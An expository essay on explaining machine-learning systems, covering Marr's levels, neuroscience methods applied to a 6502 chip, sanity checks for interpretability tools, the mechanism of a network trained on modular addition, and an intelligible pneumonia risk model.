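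The part of the chip that adds numbers shows how these levels differ. At the computational level, it returns the sum of two numbers, which lets a game update a score, for instance. At the algorithmic level, it adds binary digits column by column and carries. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, it gets 0 and carries 1 in the right-hand column, then does the same in the next, giving 100, which is 4. At the implementational level, a few transistors make up a logic gate, and a few gates make up the circuit for one column.

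The whole chip can be explained in a similar way. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits needed to carry it out. One instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip, and the next might write the result back to memory. The chip repeats this cycle for as long as it runs. Most computer science undergraduates learn this explanation, which is mechanistic but hardly mentions individual transistors.

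### What the methods of neuroscience returned

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, while 200 transistors stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

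Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders. The instructions on the cartridge make Donkey Kong different from Pitfall. If a transistor matters to only one game, that is probably because the other two don't need its circuit before their first frame.

The experiment did establish causal facts. On Woodward's account, a transistor helps explain why a game starts if disabling it keeps the game from starting. But these facts belong to Marr's implementational level. They show which hardware the game needs, but not what that hardware does.

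Jonas and Kording learned less from tuning curves, which in neuroscience plot how often a neuron fires against some property of what the animal sees. They counted each switch from off to on as a firing and plotted the rate against the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses. None of the five they present has any direct role in setting a pixel's brightness, so the curves do not even identify the hardware for a function. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game, since a circuit that happens to be busy while the screen is bright will appear to respond to brightness.

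They also looked for correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were barely correlated, but a model that assumed the transistors switched independently was badly wrong about how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in living neurons and often take it as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip's transistors produce it too, although they interact in a very simple way, so the pattern is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it.

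Dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of thousands of parts as a mixture of a few underlying signals, came closest to revealing the chip's algorithm. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals and compared these with 25 signals that engineers know the chip uses. Two of the six matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it, which are real steps in its cycle. But Jonas and Kording could recognise the match only because they already had the list of 25. Knowing that the chip alternates between reading and writing also does not explain what it does with the instructions it reads.

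They conclude that controlling the program would have helped, but more data alone would not. If the chip had done nothing but add, disabling transistors would have shown which ones addition depends on. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, since they could then have looked for one.

### Who needs which level

Few people outside engineering need all three levels. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) uses Marr's scheme to work out who needs which level. He divides the computational level into questions about *what* a system does (which outputs it gives for which inputs) and *why* that behaviour is appropriate (which regularity in the world it tracks). Questions about *how* the system works belong to the algorithmic level, and *where* questions belong to the implementational level.

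Zednik's example is a system that assesses loan applicants. The bank teller who types in the data mainly needs to know what to enter and what comes out. The employee who decides on the loan has to interpret the output, for instance that 0.794 means a high risk. Zednik assigns why-questions to this employee, the applicant and regulators, and how- and where-questions mostly to the developers.

In the toy credit model, the formulas for h1, h2 and s answer the how-question. The why-question is whether people more than a month in arrears default enough more often to justify deducting up to four points for each further month. Answering it requires the records of past borrowers, because the weights don't contain this information. Zednik therefore holds that making a system transparent to several of these groups means "looking out" at its environment instead of looking inside it.

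Zednik's scheme is useful because it shows that transparency doesn't always require examining a system's internal workings, but it matches people to questions too neatly. An applicant who earns 1,000 euros a month and wants to reapply needs to know that the lender would approve her if she were less than a month in arrears. That fact concerns which outputs go with which inputs, so it answers a what-question, which Zednik assigns mainly to the teller.

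Regulators are harder to classify. In his main discussion, Zednik says they ask why-questions, but in his conclusion he says they ask how-questions, as developers do. They may well need to ask both. If a lender's system takes the applicant's place of birth as an input, a regulator can vary it and see whether the score changes. But if the system has learned to infer the place of birth from other inputs, the regulator may have to find out how it works inside.

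### Three kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of a system's algorithm, *structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and *run* transparency is knowledge of a particular run.

A person can have any one of these without the others. When cosmologists compared two standard software packages that implemented the same model, they found unnoticed coding errors, although the model was well understood. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying only the algorithm and the code would never reveal these errors.

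The recordings of the 6502 gave Jonas and Kording nearly perfect run transparency, but their methods failed to turn it into functional transparency. Creel describes the same gap in neural networks. With the weights and an input image, a person could in principle trace every neuron's response and predict the classification, yet still not know how much each neuron contributed or why the network got the image right. Deriving a mammogram's classification from eleven million weights has the same limitation.

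Creel notes that her functional and run transparency resemble Marr's algorithmic and implementational levels. Nothing in her scheme corresponds directly to his computational level, where Zednik puts the applicant's question. The closest match is her point that run transparency includes knowing how people collected the data. Her example is scores that use past arrests to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race.

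### Is the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording discuss the fact that people designed the chip while natural selection produced the brain, and say this should make readers sceptical about generalising from one to the other. They answer that most of the other differences make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can manipulate any part of it. *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2021), a blog commentary with the same title as the study, is therefore wrong to object that they missed the basic difference between a designed system and an evolved one.

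The objection still partly applies to the removal experiment. The designers of a general-purpose processor meant every game to use the same adder and registers, so no part should be expected to be specific to Donkey Kong. A brain does not load its programs from a cartridge, and Jonas and Kording grant that a large mammalian brain is far more specialised than the chip. In flies, destroying a single neuron, H1, can noticeably change behaviour. Removing parts may therefore reveal more about brains than it did about the 6502.

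The objection is much weaker when applied to tuning curves. In any system where many things change together, whether it evolved or was manufactured, some parts will be active at the same time as something they have no role in producing.

Like the brain, a trained neural network has no engineer's diagram. Nobody designs its inner mechanisms and, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, developers almost never understand them. But researchers have the same access to a network as Jonas and Kording had to the chip, since they can record every intermediate number and change any weight. They have also borrowed the methods of neuroscience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists tuning curves among them and reports that leading researchers have called their field the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks". These efforts have shown how a small network performs modular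 addition, but for most networks there is no known answer to check the findings against.

### Findings on networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can check whether a finding depends on training by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the analysis still produces the finding, training cannot be the reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a similar check in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis picked out regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

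The paper applies the check to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to identify some property from a network's internal activity. Probes on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, could distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network passes on a scrambled version of the words it receives, and a probe can learn to recognise the scrambled form of "awful". Other findings passed the check. Probes for the latitude and longitude of named places did clearly better on the final layers of a different model than on randomised versions of it.

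Sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious tool, re-describe a layer's activity as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. A language model then writes a description of each feature, and researchers score how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that features from random networks often scored about as well as those from trained ones.

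The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few particular words or word fragments, whereas the trained networks' features became less tied to single words in the later layers. The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been accurate, but they described the incoming text rather than anything the network had learned, and the score doesn't measure this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. The researchers also ran the kind of test that Jonas and Kording had recommended, using artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced the data fairly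 well. The fourth found 43%, and it found nearly all of the features in an easier version of the test where every feature was equally common.

Woodward's account gives some reason to expect methods that intervene on a network to be safer. In one such method, causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be using. They run the network on one sentence, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another sentence, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To do this, they need a mapping from each variable in the algorithm to the part of the network that stores it.

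Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions a researcher can match any network to any algorithm. They also obtained a perfect match on language models with random weights, using a task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The interventions did change the models' output, but the complicated mapping performed the computation that the researchers would have credited to the network.

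The problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear mappings, but there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on. A match is therefore better evidence when the mapping is simple, though they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

An auditor who receives a finding of this kind can ask for the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts how many copies score at least as high as the real network, adds one, and divides by the number of copies plus one. If none of 20 copies scores that high, the result is 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

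Passing the test doesn't settle which rival explanation of the trained network is right. In the paper's example, two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either is on. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, as does one that mentions only B. To find out that both are at work, researchers have to switch off each in turn and see that the output stays the same.

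## A small network trained on modular addition: mechanistic explanation

In modular addition, numbers start again when they reach a fixed limit. On a clock the limit is 12, so four hours after ten o'clock it is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add with a limit of 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, and then worked out how it gets its answers. Their account is among the most complete of any trained network. Unlike the experiments on the 6502, it identifies what the parts do as well as which parts matter.

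### Parts, activities and organisation

For Machamer and colleagues, a mechanism consists of organised entities and activities. The heart's chambers and valves are entities, and contracting and opening are activities. The heart's organisation includes the order in which the valves open and close, without which blood would not flow in one direction.

A mechanistic explanation also has to leave out parts that contribute nothing. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test for this, which *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises. A part of a whole is a working component if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. A heart valve passes the test because damaging it weakens the pumping, and making the heart pump faster makes the valve open more often.

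Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that nobody can run both halves of this test as proper interventions, since the valve is part of the heart and the two can't be altered independently. A later defence, *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, treats the test as a guide to which experiments to run. On this view, a component is whatever lies causally between a mechanism's input and its output. This version is easy to apply to a neural network, because researchers can record or change anything between the network's input and output.

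Equations can fit a behaviour without corresponding to anything inside the system. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, therefore hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The philosopher Frances Egan considers this requirement too strict, because identifying the mathematical function a system computes can be explanatory even without such a mapping. Saying that the network adds modulo 113 does explain why it answers 7 to 100 + 20. But a table of stored answers would compute the same function, and for part of its training this network relied on stored answers for the sums it had seen. Researchers need the mapping to find out which kind of system they have.

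### Training the network

The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, but with only one layer. Its input is two numbers followed by an equals sign. A component called attention combines information about the two numbers and passes the result to 512 hidden units, which turn negative values into zero, as in the toy credit model. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

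There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but still failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on the other sums climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### Numbers as angles

The network represents each number as a position on a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock each hour spans 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. Adding two numbers means adding their angles.

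The network stores an angle as its cosine and its sine, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle. If *w* is the angle between one number and the next, two school identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

A third identity gives a score to each candidate answer *c*:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

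A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here exactly when *c* is the right answer.

For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, the coordinates of 9 are 0 and −1, and those of 5 are −0.87 and 0.5. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 2, at 60°. The score for 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is 1 apart from rounding. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

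If the network placed all 113 numbers in order around one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network gets a wider margin by using five circles at once. On one of them, neighbouring numbers are far apart, at 14/113 of a full turn, or about 45°. An answer eight places from the right one still scores 0.998 on this circle, because eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn. But the other four circles use steps of 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn, and the same wrong answer scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42 on them. If all five circles counted equally, its total would be about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

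Each step happens in an identifiable part of the network. The first table of weights turns the numbers into sines and cosines. Attention and the hidden units combine these into the sine and cosine of the sum. The last weights calculate the scores for each circle and add them up.

### Testing the formula

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by noticing regular waves in the network. As one of the two inputs increases, the activity of a typical hidden unit rises and falls at regular intervals. The first table of weights could have contained waves of 56 frequencies, but only six were strong enough to matter. The later parts of the network used five of these, one for each of the five circles.

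They then compared the network with the formula. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, of which there are about 1.4 million across all the sums. They also located the combinations of hidden units that should hold the sine and cosine of the sum for each circle. The predicted waves accounted for 93–98% of the variation in these combinations. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

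Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network to test whether it uses the formula, since a good fit alone does not show this. When they replaced the activity of the 433 units with the values the formulas predicted, the network's loss, the measure of error used in training, rose by only 3%, and the network still got the same sums right. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten combinations of hidden units that hold the sines and cosines, the network did worse than random guessing.

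The network therefore passes Craver's test in both directions. Changing the waves changes the answers, and giving the network different sums changes the waves as the formula predicts. Loss fell when the rest of the scores were removed, which suggests that much of what the formula leaves out is noise. The explanation is incomplete, though, because 79 hidden units do not closely follow a single-frequency formula.

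Knowing the mechanism also helped Nanda and colleagues explain grokking, which requires what Nagel called a genetic explanation. They tested saved versions of the network, measuring how well each did with only the five frequencies and how well it did on the training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built the circular algorithm, although its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only after this gradual change, as the network lost the memorised answers. The training program penalises large weights, which favours the circular algorithm because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

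### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. But when they held the attention constant across inputs, the network learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint between the two points. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies at 210°. Doubling this gives 420°, a full turn plus 60°, so the answer is again 2. The Clock has to multiply the two inputs, which attention makes possible, whereas the Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which hidden units can compute easily.

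The algorithms differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. The sums 1 + 1, 9 + 5 and 10 + 4 all come to 2 on the 12-hour clock, and the Clock gives 2 a score of 1 each time. The Pizza multiplies the Clock's score by the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle, so 2 scores 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.5 for 9 + 5. It scores 0 for 10 + 4 because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, although their sum is 4, so the Pizza cannot distinguish the two sums using a single circle.

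Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in their Pizza network. When they kept only one of its circles, it got 33% of the sums right, and with three it got 91%. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right. In the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula accounted for about 75%.

An algorithm can therefore fit a network's outputs fairly well even when the network uses a different one. Both the Clock and the Pizza produce the circles and waves that first led Nanda and colleagues to the Clock, so these patterns are not decisive evidence for it either. The 93–98% fit inside their network is better evidence, because the Pizza's varying strength should have made the fit worse. However, the two studies measured fit on different quantities.

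Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention between fixed and normal. Networks with more attention tended to learn the Clock and those with less the Pizza, and in wider networks the switch came at a higher level of attention. But among networks that learned to add perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work. Knowing a network's task and general design is therefore not enough to tell which algorithm it uses.

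### Causal abstraction

Researchers use causal abstraction to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the usual definition in plain terms in *Evaluating Explanations*. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm can be paired with a separate group of units in the network, so that intervening on the group corresponds systematically to intervening on the variable. The standard intervention is the *interchange*, which swaps internal values between runs on different inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes it central to the theory.

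The toy credit model shows how this works. Suppose someone proposes that the model calculates a balance (twice the income minus the arrears, or zero if that is negative) and the number of late months (arrears beyond the first month), then subtracts three times the late months from the balance. If so, h2 should store the late months. To check, we take the applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.5 and overwrite her h2 of 0.5 with 0.8, the value for someone 1.8 months behind. The network's score becomes 0.5 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.9. The proposed algorithm gives the same score when its late months change from 0.5 to 0.8, so it passes this check.

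Another algorithm gives the same scores as the network to every applicant who is more than a month behind and whose h1 is above zero. It adds 3 to twice the income and subtracts 4 for each month of arrears. If h2 stored the arrears for that calculation, the score after the overwrite would be 5 − 4 × 1.8 = −2.2. The network's score is −1.9, which rules out this proposal, and comparing ordinary scores for those applicants could not have ruled it out.

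*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures the match between the network and the algorithm by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of such swaps after which both give the same output. Because large networks often spread a variable over many units, researchers also use a distributed version, in which they translate a layer's activity into new coordinates, make the swap there and translate back.

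Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted translation can make almost any algorithm match almost any network. Their proof depends on five assumptions, including that no layer loses information about the input and that the network can already do the task. In experiments, however, they also matched an algorithm to language models with 31 and 70 million weights that had never learned the task. Simple translations can also mislead. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear translations made the variables look harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but the difference disappeared with non-linear translations.

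The theorem is a weaker objection than it first appears, because it proves only that a suitable translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The modular-addition account also largely avoids the problem, because its ten combinations are simple weighted sums of hidden units and the formula predicts in advance what each should contain.

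### When several explanations pass

Simple mappings don't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", among other ways.

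They first looked for *circuits*, subsets of a network's units and connections that lead from input to output. In the XOR network, 85 different circuits computed the function perfectly on their own, and each allowed an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logical steps. They then started from the algorithms instead, testing two candidates, and found 159 mappings that passed every interchange test, including some for each candidate. These explanations conflict because they involve different steps or put the same step in different places.

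The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

XOR is an unusually easy target, though, because it has only four input combinations on which an explanation can fail. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of valid explanations, at least up to four functions. The modular-addition formula has to match 113 scores for each of 12,769 sums, so a wrong formula would be much less likely to pass by luck. The tests for circuits were also weak, because they did not require explaining what the excluded parts were doing. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter versions of causal abstraction might help,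 but they found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single one out.

Still, more demanding tasks do not entirely remove the problem. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the work on modular addition to other mathematical operations in the same general family. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a second team later explained the same model in a way that looked just as valid but was inconsistent with the first explanation.

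Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hope to limit which explanations of a network count as mechanistic by setting four conditions. The explanation must be *model-level* (about the network itself and not, say, the software that picks words from a language model's output), *ontic* (referring to things that really exist in the network), *causal-mechanistic* (tracing the steps from input to output) and *falsifiable*. The Clock meets all four conditions as an account of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. A simple formula that only reproduced the network's answers would fail at least the ontic and causal-mechanistic conditions.

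Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. The Clock and the Pizza both add correctly, but at most one of them describes what happens on a given circle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structures, and that researchers are trying to recover this explanation.

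The results on XOR make this hard to accept without further argument. A network produces only one set of intermediate numbers for a given input. But an algorithm describes those numbers in terms of variables, and Méloux and colleagues found many ways to assign variables to the same numbers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose "explanatory virtues", which they regard as signs of truth, for choosing between explanations that meet the definition. These include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary, meaning that nobody can adjust the explanation to fit contrary evidence without making it worse. Another virtue, the use of general laws, comes from Hempel. In their view, circuit explanations are accurate and falsifiable but rarely appeal to laws or connect one circuit with another. The pattern that Zhong and colleagues found is a step towards such a law, because it relates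 a network's attention and width to the algorithm it learns.

The method they rate most highly, *compact proofs*, uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running all 12,769 sums would prove this for the addition network without any understanding of how it works. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof with nearly as strong a guarantee. The method therefore tests an explanation without relying on anyone finding it convincing, but nobody yet knows how to make it work for much larger models.

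*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the search for a single correct explanation. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and the paper argues that researchers should likewise judge a division of a network into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. It also notes that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for what it represents. In the addition network, the word could mean a pattern of activity in the hidden units or the angle that pattern represents.

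Their pluralism works well for explanations at different levels. One can describe the addition network in terms of angles or individual weights, and both descriptions are true. But pluralism does not resolve the conflict between the Clock and the Pizza, which are incompatible explanations at the same level. Méloux and colleagues mention the more radical option of no longer requiring a unique explanation and accepting any that lets us predict and control the network well enough. Someone who took that view would still have to choose between these two, since only the Pizza predicts trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. The choice between rival explanations stops mattering only when they predict the same results for every intervention anyone might want to make.

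### Explaining the whole system

Most methods for explaining AI answer one narrow question at a time, such as which inputs most affected a decision. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call this a "divide-and-conquer" strategy and argue that it cannot show how a system works as a whole. They want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, using coordinated research programmes to discover how the parts work together. They accept that this takes far more time and labour, but they think safety requires it. Nobody can test a complex system on every input, so people need to understand its organisation to anticipate what it will do in new situations.

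One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers traced the mistake to units inside the model that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not have explained why CLIP relied on it.

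The CLIP example shows that looking inside a network can explain a failure that ordinary testing had missed. It is weaker support for explaining the whole system, because the researchers needed to understand only some of CLIP's units. The explanation of the addition network covers almost the whole system, but anyone worried about the network's reliability could check it without the explanation by running all 12,769 sums.

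In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) describes how researchers *decompose* a system into parts and operations, *localise* each operation in a part, and sometimes *recompose* what they have learned into a working model. His main case is a group of units that detects curves in an image-recognition network. Researchers at OpenAI worked out the group's algorithm and rebuilt it from scratch in a new network. Nanda and colleagues also took all three steps, since replacing hidden units with formulas is a partial recomposition.

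Rabiza warns that single units are often poor candidates for the parts of a mechanism, because their arithmetic seldom shows what they contribute to the whole. The addition network is unusually convenient because most of its units are devoted to one frequency each. Larger networks may be harder to divide into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the whole field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. The many networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circles are a good test of this conjecture, because the task is simple and the algorithms are still unknown.

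### Who can use the explanation

Someone checking whether 100 + 20 gives 7 does not need an explanation in terms of sines and cosines, because doing the sum is quicker. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for theorists from explanations for non-specialists and place mechanistic interpretability in the first group. The explanation of the addition network belongs in that group, since it has mainly helped researchers who study how networks learn. Nanda and colleagues say that it took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

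Developers could use an explanation of this kind to find weaknesses. A developer who knew that a network used the Pizza algorithm, for example, would know to test numbers on opposite sides of a circle and could add circles to compensate. An auditor could use it to check a claim about a network's internals, such as that it no longer relies on memorised training examples. For the addition network, the auditor could settle this by measuring its performance without the five frequencies. Its answers to the training sums would not be enough, because they were correct both before and after it lost the memorised answers.

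Kästner and Crook also consider the person who oversees a high-risk system. They point out that under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, this person is expected to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to be able to intervene. The overseer needs a conclusion that specialists have drawn from the trigonometry, such as "check the answer when the two inputs are far apart on the circle", but probably not the trigonometry itself. The overseer must trust that the specialists found the right mechanism, because specialists who mistook a Pizza network for a Clock would see no reason to give this warning.

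## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

A model needs no reverse-engineering if its designers keep it to a form that people can read. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built such a model to predict which patients with pneumonia will die. A large research project in the mid-1990s had compared several kinds of machine learning on the same task. The project wanted to help doctors admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for those patients, safer.

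The most accurate models in the 1990s were neural networks. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Another method in the comparison produced written rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

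The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew how to remove it, for instance by retraining without the asthmatic patients. They were more worried about dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, a network might rate pregnancy as protective if pregnant women also received more intensive care. They therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

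### A sum of curves

The model from 2015 is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. Its formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its "log odds". The constant β0 sets the baseline risk. Each fj is a curve that shows how one fact about the patient, such as age, raises or lowers the log odds. Each fij does the same for a pair of facts and can be drawn as a coloured grid. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

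With a baseline risk of 10%, β0 is about −2.2. The age curve adds 0.35 for an 86-year-old, which brings the log odds to −1.85 and the risk to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If it adds exactly 1 and everything else is average, an 86-year-old with such a fever has log odds of −0.85, or a risk of 30%.

Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Each record held 46 facts, from age and blood pressure to laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. The model had 56 terms, one for each fact and ten for pairs of facts. The training program picked those ten pairs from 1,035 possible ones.

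They also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The AUCs Caruana and colleagues report for the two tasks are:

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Single curves only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
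| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and LogitBoost each combine many decision trees. The comparison omits neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records in the 1990s. The same margin here would put them at around 0.86, level with the GA2M.

### What the curves revealed

The new model gave asthma its own graph, which showed a lower risk. The graphs also exposed patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Staff had apparently entered zero when the rate was normal or they had not measured it.

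An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by changing it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose the term is −0.3, and an asthmatic patient who is otherwise average has a predicted risk of 7.6%. Deleting the term raises this to 10%, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 13%. Nothing in the model favours one repair over the other. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a later repair of a similar model, which gave asthmatics an average risk, and calls the edit conservative because one could argue that their risk should be above average.

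### Explaining the score and explaining the deaths

The asthma term correctly and completely explains why this patient's predicted risk is only 7.6%. A doctor can check this by removing asthma from the input, which returns the figure to 10%. But the term doesn't explain why asthmatic patients died less often, which was because hospitals sent them to intensive care. The model's curves don't show this because none of its 46 inputs is about treatment. The researchers had to learn it from people who knew how hospitals worked.

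Woodward's account helps to show what went wrong. In those hospitals, a history of asthma lowered patients' risk of dying because it changed how doctors treated them. If treatment is held fixed, asthma raises the risk. The model gives only the combined effect. Using it to decide admissions would have changed the treatment, and therefore the effect that the model had measured.

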